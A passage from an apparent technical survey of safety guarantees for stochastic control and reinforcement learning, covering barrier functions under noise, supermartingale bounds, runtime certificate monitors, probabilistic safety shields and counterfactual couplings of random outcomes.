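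Requiring one control to work against every disturbance can be too strict for some goals. Goubault and Putot (2023), in *Guaranteed approximations of arbitrarily quantified reachability problems*, distinguish this from the weaker requirement that each disturbance has some control that compensates for it. The weaker requirement suits a controller that knows the disturbance. They call the stronger one "most often a too constrained problem" when the goal is to reach an exact point at an exact time. They relax it by letting the system arrive at any time within a window, or anywhere within a set distance of the target. On the windy ledge, no move guarantees that the robot will be on the middle tile after the next gust, but heading for the middle guarantees that it will be within one tile of it.

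Worst-case proofs are often criticized for giving a very unlikely disturbance the same weight as a common one. Suppose the windy ledge also has a one-in-a-billion chance, at each step, of a gust that pushes the robot two tiles. An adversary could send that gust at once, and no move would save the robot, so a worst-case analysis classifies all three tiles as unsafe. But under the centring policy, the robot's chance of falling within 1,000 steps is about one in a million. Similarly, if any oncoming driver might swerve at any moment, a worst-case analysis classifies every car on the road as unsafe.

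Omidi and colleagues report that most work on safety in stochastic control replaces randomness with an adversary. They argue that overly cautious policies severely restrict what real systems can do, even though high-risk events are rare. In *Risk-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Control of Stochastic Linear Systems*, Esmaeili, Niknejad and Modares (2025) call the resulting controllers "robust but conservative" and add that the method becomes less effective when the noise has no upper limit.

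Esmaeili and colleagues instead accept a risk ε at each step. To stay within that risk, they keep the average next position at least √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations inside the boundary, which is about 10 standard deviations for a 1 per cent risk. This is cautious, since 2.3 would be enough for normally distributed noise and a single boundary. But the margin is finite, whereas a worst-case proof would need an infinite one.

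An engineer can also keep the worst-case proof and estimate how often its assumption fails. In the earlier example, the safe set runs from −1 to 1, the controller aims for 0, and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. The system stays safe as long as the noise never exceeds 1 in size. The probability that it exceeds 1 is about 1 in 1.7 million per step, so by the union bound the chance of a violation within 1,000 steps is at most about 0.06 per cent. This argument applies the weaker version of the positive result to the seeds in which the noise stays within the limit.

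*Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (2025) weakens the adversary instead. At each step the adversary chooses only a probability distribution, and the disturbance is then drawn at random from it. If the adversary on the ledge could choose any distribution in which no gust exceeds two tiles and two-tile gusts have a probability of at most one in a billion, the centring robot would have at most about a one-in-a-million chance of falling within 1,000 steps. The engineer would need only a reliable upper limit on the chance of a two-tile gust, not the exact probabilities.

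## Proofs that rely on averages: barrier functions under noise

A worst-case proof does not use how likely each disturbance is. Control engineers who want to use that information often take a deterministic proof and require its main inequality to hold only on average. They often do this with barrier functions, and it can go wrong in two ways.

### The deterministic proof

Let h be a function of the state that is zero or more on the safe states and negative elsewhere. For a system under a given controller, h is a barrier function if there is a fixed number a between 0 and 1 such that, from every state,

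h(next state) ≥ a · h(present state).

With a = 0.9, for example, h can lose at most a tenth of its value in one step. By induction, its value after k steps is at least aᵏ · h(starting state). This lower bound approaches zero but never drops below it, so a system that starts safe stays safe. If the system starts outside the safe set, where h is negative, the same inequality makes the violation shrink at every step.

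A controller can enforce the inequality while it runs. Cosner and colleagues describe a filter that changes the action proposed by a robot's ordinary controller only as much as the inequality requires. In a stochastic environment, the next state isn't known when the filter selects an action, so the usual practice is to evaluate h at the average next state.

### The Jensen gap

Suppose a robot is safe at positions from −1 to 1, and the barrier function is h(x) = 1 − x². Its next position has mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.5. At the mean, h is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so a filter that evaluates h only at the mean accepts the move. But the average of x² is the square of the mean plus the variance, or 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06, so the average of h is −0.06. If the noise is normally distributed, the robot has a 42 per cent chance of ending the step outside the safe set.

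The difference between 0.19 and −0.06 is the Jensen gap, which for this h always equals the variance. For other concave functions, Cosner and colleagues show that the gap is at most half the greatest curvature of h times the total variance of the next state. Zhao, Cai and Yin (2026) point out in *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints* that the same bound holds even if h is not concave.

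A filter can therefore subtract a correction c for the gap and require

h(average next state) − c ≥ a · h(present state).

This restricts the choice of a. With a variance of 0.25, the average of h can be at most 0.75, which a controller achieves by aiming for the middle. A robot already in the middle has h = 1, so it cannot meet the condition if a is above 0.75.

When h is convex, as it can be for a robot that has to stay outside a circle, the average of h is at least h at the average state. Checking only the average state is then conservative, though the filter's optimization problem is harder to solve.

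### Averages over many runs

A barrier condition that holds on average does not keep every run safe. Zhao and colleagues simulated a system that must stay on one side of a straight line, with a controller that receives only noisy measurements. Here h is linear, so there is no Jensen gap, and the ordinary barrier filter satisfies the average condition for its estimate of the state. Only 5 of 100 runs stayed safe with this filter, compared with 76 when the inequality included an extra margin and none without a filter.

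For example, suppose h is now 0.5, and its next value is 1 with probability 0.7 and −0.5 with probability 0.3. The average next value is 0.55, which is higher than the current value, so the average condition holds for every a between 0 and 1. The system still has a 30 per cent chance of leaving the safe set in this step.

The induction from the deterministic proof still works for averages. It shows that after k steps the average of h over all runs is at least aᵏ · h(starting state), and so is never negative. But this average can be nonnegative even when some runs have left the safe set, because runs deep inside the set offset them.

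### A refuted theorem

This second problem led to the false theorem mentioned earlier, which said that certain continuous-time systems stay safe with probability 1. Clark (2020) stated it in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, which *Automatica* published in 2021. Without noise, such a system stays safe if h never falls at a rate greater than its own value, because h then shrinks no faster than e⁻ᵗ. For noisy systems, Clark replaced the rate of change of h with its average. The formula for this average includes a term for the curvature of h, the continuous-time counterpart of the Jensen gap, so Clark dealt with the first problem.

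The counterexample of So and colleagues is Brownian motion with h(x) = x. A particle that starts at 1 has a 32 per cent chance of going below zero within one unit of time and a 92 per cent chance within 100. Given unlimited time, it goes below zero with probability 1, even though its average position stays at 1.

Clark's proof picks a small positive level θ, splits time at the moments when h crosses θ, and compares h with a second quantity, U, which starts at θ. While h is below θ, U receives the same random pushes as h and also falls at the steady rate θ. While h is above θ, U stays constant. Suppose U never exceeds either h or θ. Then the average of U falls by at most θt up to time t, so the chance that U drops below −ε by then is at most θt/ε. Since h is never below U, the same bound applies to h, and choosing a small enough θ makes the bound arbitrarily small.

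The error is in the argument that U never exceeds h or θ, which relies on the induction over crossings described earlier. In a discrete-time proof, the k-th step of an induction reaches time k, so the steps together cover all of time. But an induction that reaches times 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on never reaches time 1. The symmetry of Brownian motion lets So and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, all the later crossings in Clark's sequence happen at the same instant as the first.

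At least three other theorems in Clark's paper depend on this one, including a result for controllers with noisy sensors. Clark tested the condition on simulated agents avoiding collisions and reported that it kept them safe, so the simulations did not expose the mistake. A paper by So, Clark and colleagues cites five later papers that used the guarantee. *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions for Economics* (2023) reports the counterexample and adopts the additional terms needed for safety.

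The corrected condition is

average rate of change of h ≥ s²/h − h² · g(h),

where s is the size of the noise in h, and g is an increasing function with g(0) = 0. Near the boundary the last term is negligible, while s²/h grows without limit. If s is 1, the average inward push has to be about 10 at h = 0.1 and about 100 at h = 0.01. This is twice the push of s²/(2h) that is enough when the noise has constant size.

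So and colleagues derived the condition from reciprocal barrier functions, such as 1/h, which go to infinity at the boundary. Clark had claimed safety with probability 1 for these as well, using the same kind of induction. So and colleagues could neither complete that proof nor find a counterexample, so they proved the result by a different method.

### Supermartingales and Ville's inequality

Since few real controllers can apply unlimited control input, much of the work on noisy systems bounds the probability of leaving the safe set instead. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability* (Nishimura and Hoshino, 2022) gives conditions for safety with probability 1 and a separate barrier condition for estimating the probability that a run stays safe. In discrete time, the standard tool is the supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected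 next value, given the past, is at most its present value. A gambler's money is a supermartingale if every bet is fair or unfavourable.

If a supermartingale W starts at W₀ and is never negative, then by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever rises above a level L is at most W₀/L. For example, a gambler who starts with £10, makes only fair bets and never borrows has at most a 10 per cent chance of ever reaching £100. To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching £100 and gets there with probability p. The average final amount is then at least £100 × p. Fair bets cannot raise the average above £10, so p is at most 0.1. This bound covers the whole run, so there is no need to add up a separate risk for each step.

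To apply this to safety, suppose that h never exceeds some maximum M and that, from every state, the average of h(next state) is at least a · h(present state). Fix a horizon of K steps and define

Wₖ = M − aᴷ⁻ᵏ · h(state at step k).

Since h is at most M, Wₖ is never negative. At the next step, the average of h may be smaller by a factor of a, but the power of a in front of it has one factor fewer, so the average of W does not rise. If the system leaves the safe set, h is negative and W is above M. Ville's inequality then gives

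chance of leaving within K steps ≤ W₀/M = 1 − aᴷ · h(starting state)/M.

Cosner and colleagues prove a more general version, adapting a result from the 1960s by Harold Kushner. Their version covers cases where the average condition falls short by a fixed amount, as happens when a filter ignores part of the Jensen gap. It also bounds the chance of a large violation, in which h falls below some negative level.

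### How loose the bound is

With h(x) = 1 − x² again and normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.2, a controller that always aims for the middle keeps the average of h at 0.96, so it meets the condition with a = 0.96. Starting from the middle, the bound on the chance of leaving the safe set within 10 steps is 34 per cent, while the actual chance is about 6 in a million. For 100 steps, the bound is 98 per cent.

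The bound is too high partly because it has to hold for every system that meets the average condition, and some of these are much more dangerous than others. In a one-dimensional test by Cosner and colleagues, the system drifts two units to the right at each step unless the controller resists, and the filter resists only as much as the condition requires. At the same noise level and with the same a, it aims for a point to the right of the middle, at 98 per cent of the system's present distance from the middle. The position therefore wanders towards the edge, and the chance of leaving within 10 steps is at least 8 per cent. The 34 per cent bound is at most about four times the true chance for this controller, and nearly 60,000 times the true chance for the one that aims for the middle.

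Cosner and colleagues ran 500 one-second simulations of the one-dimensional system for a range of noise levels, and 500 of an inverted pendulum from each of many starting positions. In another 500, a point mass had to stay inside a square while the ordinary controller pushed it towards a wall. A filter that allowed for the noise had fewer and smaller violations than one that evaluated h at the average next state. Cosner and colleagues call their bound "quite conservative" in this test.

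They also simulated a four-legged robot walking along a path 7 metres long and 1 metre wide, running each of three controllers 50 times. The controller without a filter had the largest violations, and the filter with a Jensen correction had the fewest and smallest. They estimated the correction from 15 minutes of simulated walking. With their setting of a = 0.99 and a start on the centre line, the chance of leaving the path is at most 63 per cent within 100 steps and at most 95 per cent within 300.

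In a 2024 paper, Cosner and colleagues tighten the bound with Freedman's inequality, which uses the variance of each step. Suppose h is at most 10, starts at 5 and does not fall on average, no step takes it more than 1 below its expected value, and its standard deviation per step is 0.1. Over 100 steps, Ville's inequality bounds the chance of leaving the safe set at 50 per cent and Freedman's at 0.3 per cent. If the standard deviation is 0.5, Freedman's bound is 63 per cent, which is worse than Ville's. The method doesn't need an upper limit on h, but it needs a limit on how far h can fall below its expected value in one step. Normally distributed noise generally breaks that limit unless h has a lower limit.

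*A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) explains why barrier bounds are loose by comparing them with an exact calculation. The exact method works backwards from the horizon, computing the chance of failure from every state at every step. A barrier bound replaces this with two numbers: the certificate's highest value at the start, and the most it can rise on average in one step from any safe state. The bound adds the second number at every step, even if the system is rarely in the state where the rise is greatest.

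In one example, a position starts within 0.25 of zero, receives noise of standard deviation 0.1 at each step and has to stay between −1 and 1 for 10 steps. The actual chance of staying within these limits is above 98 per cent. A fourth-degree polynomial certificate guarantees a chance of at least 82.75 per cent. A cruder certificate, equal to 0 on safe states and 1 on unsafe ones, guarantees nothing, because a position at the edge has a 50 per cent chance of leaving at the next step.

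Laurenti and Lahijanian also prove that dividing the states into ever smaller cells gives bounds that converge to the true probability, though smaller cells require more computation. Barrier bounds have no such convergence guarantee. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) finds from a similar analysis that some existing certificates impose needlessly strict conditions on unsafe states, and relaxes those conditions.

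### Bounding each step instead of the average

*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) replaces the average condition with a requirement that the original inequality, h(next state) ≥ a · h(present state), hold with probability at least 1 − d from every safe state. The system then stays safe for K steps with probability at least (1 − d)ᴷ. This bound does not assume that failures at different steps are independent, because the probability of failure is at most d from every safe state, regardless of the earlier steps.

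Their simulations used d = 0.1 and 20 steps, which guarantees only a 12 per cent chance of staying safe. In 400 runs for each method, far more than 12 per cent stayed safe. The average-based filter of Cosner and colleagues could still find an action at higher noise levels than the new filters could, but it did not reach the required chance of safety. However, the comparison used a = 0.01, and at that value the average condition guarantees almost nothing, because the bound from Ville's inequality allows at least a 99 per cent chance of leaving the safe set in the first step.

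Mestres and colleagues also tested a real four-legged robot on a slippery, sloping ramp. The robot consistently left the safe strip both with no filter and with a filter that ignored the noise. With one of the new filters, it stayed on the strip in four of five runs, but five runs are too few to check a probability.

### Certificates that hold with probability 1

Conditions on average behavior can prove some properties with probability 1. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that starts 10 units from a target. Each step takes it 0.01 units forward with probability 3/4 and 0.01 units back with probability 1/4, so its distance from the target falls by 0.005 units on average. Because the distance cannot be negative, the robot reaches the target with probability 1. Reaching the target is a liveness property,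 and unlucky steps can only delay it. For a safety property, a single unlucky step near the boundary can be enough to violate it permanently.

In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) study certificates that keep these two parts separate. Each certificate has an invariant, a set that the system stays in with probability 1, and uses an average condition only for progress within that set. They show that reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, could supply the second part. If the agent earns rewards only once it reaches a goal, and later rewards count for less, its expected total reward rises on average as it gets closer to the goal. Subtracting this total from its maximum gives a quantity that falls on average.

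The theorem assumes that the agent's policy meets its specification with probability 1, so anyone using a learned estimate still has to check the resulting certificate. Abate and colleagues tested the idea on a small grid world, where they could calculate the expected rewards exactly.

### Monitoring a certificate in use

A certificate is valid only if the model behind it is right. A single step that breaks the inequality proves the model wrong in a deterministic system, but in a stochastic system it may occur by chance even when the model is right, because the inequality only constrains an average.

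Giacobbe and colleagues therefore have a monitor bet against the certificate. It starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each step, stakes part of it on the certificate's value falling by less than the average condition requires. While the condition holds, no betting strategy can increase the monitor's wealth on average, so its wealth is a nonnegative supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so an alarm set at that level has at most a 5 per cent chance of going off falsely, however long the monitor runs.

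For the robot that slips, a forward step scores −1/4 and a slip scores 3/4, so the average score is zero at the slip rate of 1/4 that the model assumes. If the monitor stakes half its wealth on each step, a forward step multiplies its wealth by 0.875 and a slip multiplies it by 1.375. If the robot actually slips half the time, the monitor's wealth typically reaches 20 in a little over 30 steps.

Smaller errors take much longer to detect. In one simulated system, Giacobbe and colleagues weakened the controller's response by 20 per cent, and all three monitors raised the alarm in all 50 runs, with medians of 1,349 to 2,264 observations. When they weakened it by 5 per cent, the average condition failed at every step, but the monitors raised the alarm in only 12 to 19 of the 50 runs. A monitor that gave more weight to past observations from nearby states was better at finding errors confined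 to certain states. Across 18 altered control settings, it raised the alarm in 84 per cent of runs, compared with 30 per cent for a monitor that weighted all past observations equally. The number of observations needed to guarantee detection with a given probability grows with the inverse square of the error, so halving the error roughly quadruples the number needed.

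## Safety filters: two guarantees that cannot both survive a tolerated risk

A barrier-function filter corrects a controller's action just before a machine carries it out. A shield does the same for an agent that picks from a list of actions, including an agent that is still learning. It checks each proposed action against a safety specification and replaces any that would violate it. Building a shield requires a model of the environment, but not knowledge of how the agent works.

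### The classical shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the idea with a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open inlet valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Once opened, it can therefore add 6 litres before it can be closed, so the shield blocks it from opening when the level is above 93 litres.

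To find such limits, the designer treats the environment as an adversary. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes a calculation that starts from the unsafe states. It marks as dangerous every state from which the environment can force a move to an unsafe or dangerous state, whatever the agent does, and repeats this until there are no more states to mark. The remaining states form the winning region, and the shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in that region.

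Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, state two guarantees for such filters in a form that also covers tolerated risk. They call a policy safe if its probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most a chosen limit. The guarantees are:

- strong safety: every policy is safe once the filter has corrected it;
- strong permissiveness: the filter never changes a policy that was already safe.

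Either guarantee is easy to meet alone. A filter can meet the first by always imposing the safest action, or the second by never intervening. The classical shield meets both when the limit is zero.

### Why one step is enough at zero risk

The first guarantee follows by the usual induction, with the winning region as the invariant set. The shield always has an action to allow, because every state in the region has at least one action that keeps the system in the region whatever happens.

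For the second, suppose a policy has some chance of reaching a point where it proposes an action that the shield blocks. One possible outcome of that action lies outside the region, where every later policy has some chance of reaching an unsafe state. The original policy therefore has a positive probability of reaching that point, taking the action, getting that outcome and ending in an unsafe state, so it was not safe.

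Neither argument requires a deterministic environment, and Alshiekh and colleagues model theirs as an MDP. A policy's total risk is the sum of contributions from branches for the possible random outcomes. No contribution is negative, so the sum is zero only if each one is zero. A single bad branch therefore shows that the policy is unsafe, and the shield can check each step without knowing what the policy would do on other branches.

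### The impossibility theorem

Like other worst-case methods, a zero-risk shield can be too cautious. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver packages among buildings, with a 5 per cent chance that wind would push it off course. A zero-risk shield forced it to take a long detour. The drone learned faster and earned more reward with shields that tolerated a 3 or 5 per cent risk over 20 steps than with the zero-risk shield or no shield.

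However, Heck and colleagues prove that for every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which no filter can meet both guarantees. In their example, an agent enters one of two states, here called room A and room B, with probability 1/2 each. Each room offers a safe action and a fatal one, and the risk limit is 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room has a risk of exactly 0.5, so it counts as safe, but if a policy takes the fatal action in both rooms, the agent is certain to die.

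The filter has a full model of the environment, the history of the run, and the action the policy currently proposes. It may randomize its choice of action. It has no information about what the policy would have proposed in the other room.

Suppose that some filter meets both guarantees, and apply it to the policy that takes the fatal action in both rooms. There are two cases:

- The filter changes the action in room A. It must then make the same change to the policy that takes the fatal action in A and the safe one in B, because in room A the two policies give it identical information. But that second policy is safe, so the filter has broken strong permissiveness.
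- The filter leaves the action in room A alone. To meet strong safety, it must then change the action in room B. It must make the same change to the policy that takes the safe action in A and the fatal one in B, because in room B it again has identical information. That policy is safe too, so the filter has again broken strong permissiveness.

For other limits, the proof adds a chance event before the coin toss. With a limit of 0.1, for example, the agent can die at once with probability 0.05, escape at once with probability 0.85, and otherwise reach the coin toss. Its total risk is then at most 0.1 exactly when its risk after reaching the coin toss is at most 0.5.

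### What causes the conflict

In the earlier two-door example, the agent could not see the coin. Here the filter knows which way the coin fell, since it knows which room the agent is in. It lacks the policy's plan for the other room. The policy's risk is

½ · (risk in room A) + ½ · (risk in room B),

and a single run reveals only one of the two terms. An engineer who could read the whole policy could calculate both terms in advance and accept or reject it. Shields are meant to work without such an analysis.

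The two guarantees conflict only if the limit is higher than the lowest risk that any policy can achieve. Randomness in the environment is not enough, because the classical shield meets both guarantees in stochastic environments at zero risk. A filter can also meet both when the limit equals the lowest achievable risk. Any avoidable risk, on any branch, then takes the policy over the limit, so the filter can block it without information about the other branches.

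The environment does not have to be random either. If the agent chooses its room by tossing its own coin, the proof also works in a deterministic environment. But if neither the environment nor the policy is random, there is only one branch and the risk is either 0 or 1, so a limit of 0.5 permits the same policies as a limit of 0. Random environments matter here because they often have no zero-risk policy, or no useful one, so the designer has to tolerate some risk.

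### Permission that depends on the past

If some risk is tolerated, the current state also no longer determines which actions are acceptable. Heck and colleagues give an example with three states in a row. In each of the first two, the agent can move on safely or take an action that kills it with probability 0.1. In the third, it faces a 0.1 risk of death whatever it does. Its total risk is 0.1 if it never takes the risky action, 0.19 if it takes it once and 0.271 if it takes it twice.

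With a limit of 0.2, the agent may take the risky action in the second state only if it did not take it in the first. The current state and action are the same whether or not the agent took the earlier risk, so a filter without memory cannot distinguish the two cases.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed this kind of memoryless filter. For each action, the filter calculates the lowest risk the agent can still achieve after taking that action. It allows the action if that risk, multiplied by a fixed factor δ, is no higher than the risk of the safest available action.

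In the three-state example, the filter compares δ × 0.19 with 0.1 in both of the first two states. If δ is 0.5, it allows the risky action both times, and the total risk can reach 0.271. If δ is 0.6, it blocks the action both times, although taking it once would be within the limit. Because the comparison is the same in both states, no value of δ makes the filter allow the action only once.

A fixed factor can fail even over a single step. If the limit is 0.2 and the safest action has a risk of 0.2, a filter with δ = 0.5 also allows an action with a risk of 0.4. If the safest action has no risk and the only alternative has a risk of 0.2, the filter blocks the alternative even though every policy is within the limit.

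Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can still make a violation likely. In the arcade game Pac-Man, their filter nonetheless raised the share of wins in 300 training games against one ghost from 4 to 84 per cent. Against three ghosts in a larger maze, the share rose only from 1 to 7 per cent.

Könighofer and colleagues defend filters that ignore past risks. Their own rule allows an action if the agent could still keep its risk from that point on below the limit. They object that a filter with memory would restrict an agent because of risks it had already survived. But they also show the drawback with an example in which an agent can take an action with a 0.1 risk at each of four steps, and the limit over the four steps is 0.1. The filter allows the action every time, for a total risk of 34 per cent. The rule is a sensible way to judge the rest of a run, but it does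 not bound the risk of the whole run.

Researchers still use such filters because they are easier to compute. For example, *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a memoryless shield that ignores accumulated risk to keep the computation tractable.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Heck and colleagues propose filters that do keep track of the past. Each gives up part of one guarantee.

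The optimistic shield assumes that the policy takes the safest possible actions on every branch the run did not follow. It starts with a budget equal to the limit minus the lowest achievable risk. At each step, it calculates how much the proposed choice would raise the lowest achievable risk and multiplies this increase by the probability of having reached that point. It allows the choice if the running total of these products stays within the budget.

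This shield never blocks a safe policy, because the total along any one path cannot exceed the policy's true excess risk. But it does not guarantee strong safety. In the two-room example, the budget is 0.5 and the fatal action adds ½ × 1 = 0.5 to the total in either room. The shield therefore allows the action in both rooms, and an agent whose policy takes it in both is certain to die. The shield guarantees only that some safe policy could have made the choices it allows along any single path.

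The pessimistic shield assumes that the policy will take the most dangerous possible actions on the other branches. The policy gains credit by choosing actions that lower the highest possible risk, again weighted by the probability of reaching that point. Until it has enough credit, the shield allows only the safest actions. In the two-room example, the policy needs a credit of 0.5 and can gain it only by choosing the safe action in the room it reaches. The shield therefore blocks the fatal action in both rooms, and the final risk is zero although the limit is 0.5. Every corrected policy is safe, but the shield also blocks many policies that were already safe.

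The three-state example shows the same difference. A policy that takes the risky action first and then plays safe has a total risk of 0.19. The optimistic shield allows it because the first action uses 0.09 of the 0.1 budget. The pessimistic shield blocks the risky action because it requires a credit of 0.071 and that action gains none. A policy that starts with the safe action gains a credit of 0.081 and can then take any action in the second state.

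A saturated shield is safe, but allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. In the two-room example, such a shield can allow the fatal action with probability up to p in A and up to 1 − p in B, for any p from 0 to 1, which keeps the total risk at or below 0.5. Setting p to 1 allows the action in A and never in B, setting it to 0 does the reverse, and setting it to one half allows the action with probability up to one half in each room. Each of these shields blocks some safe policies that another would allow, so the designer has to choose between them.

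Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm for finding one, so they build shields that approach one. The offline version starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through a log of the agent's past choices and permits each one if the shield would still be safe against every policy. The order matters because permitting one choice can leave too little of the tolerated risk to permit another.

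The online version builds the filter as the agent operates, but extends it only between runs. Extending it during a run would be unsafe, even if every version of the filter were safe by itself. In the two-room example, it would permit the fatal action in whichever room the run reached, A or B, so a policy that takes the fatal action in both rooms would never be blocked.

### How the filters performed

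Heck and colleagues tested the filters in four simulated environments: a slippery corridor with a pit, a device that manages its battery power, and two drone-delivery grids. Each environment had one agent that pursued reward without regard to safety, one that had learned to prefer safe choices, and one that acted at random. Testing each agent at three risk limits made 36 combinations. The offline filters used logs of one million steps.

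The table shows three of the combinations. The first number in each cell is the percentage probability of reaching a bad state, and the second is the percentage of the agent's choices that the filter allowed. The additive filter is a variant of the fixed-factor filter that uses a difference in risk instead of a ratio. The memoryless filter comes from the same kind of log as the offline filter but uses only the current state.

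| Filter | Corridor, random agent, limit 5% | Small drone grid, reward-seeking agent, limit 20% | Large drone grid, reward-seeking agent, limit 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 / 100 | 24.0 / 100 | 91.2 / 100 |
| Classical | 0 / 11.6 | 0 / 20.7 | 0 / 16.0 |
| Additive | 0 / 11.6 | 24.0 / 100 | 13.9 / 91.5 |
| Optimistic | 73.1 / 100 | 24.2 / 100 | 58.6 / 96.7 |
| Pessimistic | 0 / 11.6 | 0 / 20.7 | 0 / 16.0 |
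| Offline | 5.0 / 14.2 | 20.0 / 65.6 | 20.0 / 74.3 |
| Online | 4.9 / 13.4 | 16.0 / 53.8 | 19.7 / 73.3 |
| Memoryless | 0 / 11.6 | 5.4 / 23.9 | 0 / 16.0 |

The optimistic shield barely intervened in the corridor, where the random agent's risk was more than fourteen times the limit. The pessimistic shield behaved almost exactly like the classical one throughout, so its extra bookkeeping gained nothing. The offline and online filters used much more of the permitted risk without exceeding it. In the large drone grid, the additive filter stayed within the limit and was more permissive than either of them, but nothing guaranteed that result. In the small grid, it let the agent exceed the limit.

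More data did not always help the filters that use the full history. With a random agent in the small drone grid, the offline filter allowed 72.2 per cent of choices, the same share as the classical shield. At a limit of 20 per cent, the memoryless filter allowed 81.2 per cent. A random agent seldom repeats a long history exactly, but a memoryless filter can use earlier data about a state regardless of how the agent reached it.

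Some of the risk figures are hard to compare because Heck and colleagues calculated most of them exactly but estimated those for the optimistic, pessimistic and online filters from simulated runs of 50 steps. In the power-management environment, the additive and optimistic filters both allowed practically all of the reward-seeking agent's choices, yet their listed risks are 48 and about 16 per cent respectively, probably because the short runs missed later failures.

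The online filter handled between 700 and 1,800 choices per second, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the classical shield. The filters built from data needed at most 500 megabytes of extra memory. All of them require a correct model of the environment's probabilities. The largest environment had about 87,000 states.

### Declaring risk in advance

Another approach has the agent supply the missing information. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025), the agent declares with each action how much risk it may take from each possible next state. The average of these allowances, weighted by the states' probabilities, must not exceed the agent's current allowance. No allowance may be lower than the least risk achievable from that state.

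In the two-room example, the agent starts with an allowance of 0.5. Before the coin toss, it can assign 1 to room A and 0 to room B, or the reverse, or 0.5 to each, but it cannot assign 1 to both. If it then reaches room A, the filter lets it take the fatal action with probability 1 only if it assigned 1 to that room. The filter still observes only one branch, but the agent's prior declaration limits what it could have done on the other.

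Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that chooses its actions and allowances under these rules stays within the limit. The best such policy earns close to the most reward that any safe policy could, and the gap shrinks as the estimates of the lowest achievable risk improve. This result is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which concerns filters that must work with any policy as it stands. Here the policy must plan its use of risk and commit to that plan before chance determines the branch.

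The method requires known transition probabilities for the part of the environment that affects safety. *ProSh* (2025) extends risk budgets to agents without a known model, but its guarantees are approximate and cover only expected discounted cost.

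## What "would have happened" means when outcomes are random

A safety filter has no information about what a policy would have done on the branches that a run did not follow, yet many safety claims are about those branches. For instance, the claim that an agent did no damage compares what happened with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. There is only one such alternative run in a deterministic environment, but there can be many in a stochastic one, so anyone writing a proof about "the" run without the agent has to specify which one they mean.

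### Four readings

Suppose patients with some illness recover with probability 0.5 if a doctor does nothing and with probability 0.6 if the doctor gives them a drug. One patient has taken the drug. There are four common ways to understand what would have happened without it:

- Compare the distributions. Set the 0.6 chance of recovery with the drug beside the 0.5 chance without it, and ask nothing about this particular patient.
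- Compare with a fresh run. Simulate an untreated patient with new, independent random draws.
- Compare on the same seed. Write the outcome as a function of the action and the noise, and work out what doing nothing would have led to with the random draws that the treated patient had.
- Infer the seed and rerun. Use the treated patient's outcome to work out which draws were possible, and then see what doing nothing would have led to with those draws.

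Every reading except the comparison of distributions needs a coupling, which is a rule for pairing the chance outcomes of the two runs. Formally, a coupling is a joint distribution over the two runs' outcomes in which each run's outcomes keep their correct probabilities. A fresh run pairs the outcomes independently. Using the same seed pairs them through the function that turns noise into outcomes. Inferring the seed also uses that function, but keeps only the pairs that fit what happened.

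Under the fresh-run reading, an agent that does nothing would seem to change the outcome for half of all patients, even when the baseline is also doing nothing, because two untreated patients with independent luck have different outcomes half the time. If both runs use the same seed, their outcomes are always the same.

A programmer knows a simulation's seed, but nobody knows a real patient's, so the usual method for recorded data is to infer it. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, compare the question of what would have happened with one from medical malpractice cases, whether the patient would have escaped the injury if the doctors had given proper care. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, ask the same question about a whole series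 of decisions. Given a record of one run, their algorithm looks for a better series of actions that differs from the actual one in at most a chosen number of steps.

### How the coupling changes the amount of harm

The two recovery rates don't determine how many patients the drug harms, meaning those who don't recover with it but would have recovered without it. The table shows three couplings, each with a recovery rate of 60 per cent with the drug and 50 per cent without it.

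| Patients who would recover | Least harm | Independent | Most harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either way | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Only with the drug | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Only without the drug | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Neither way | 40% | 20% | 0% |

The chance of harm is therefore 0, 0.2 or 0.4, and other couplings give every value in between. Simple functions produce all three columns. Let the noise p be uniform between 0 and 1, and let an untreated patient recover if p is at most 0.5. If treated patients recover when p is at most 0.6, the drug harms nobody. If they recover when p is between 0.2 and 0.8, it harms the 20 per cent with p below 0.2. If they recover when p is above 0.4, it harms the 40 per cent with p at most 0.4.

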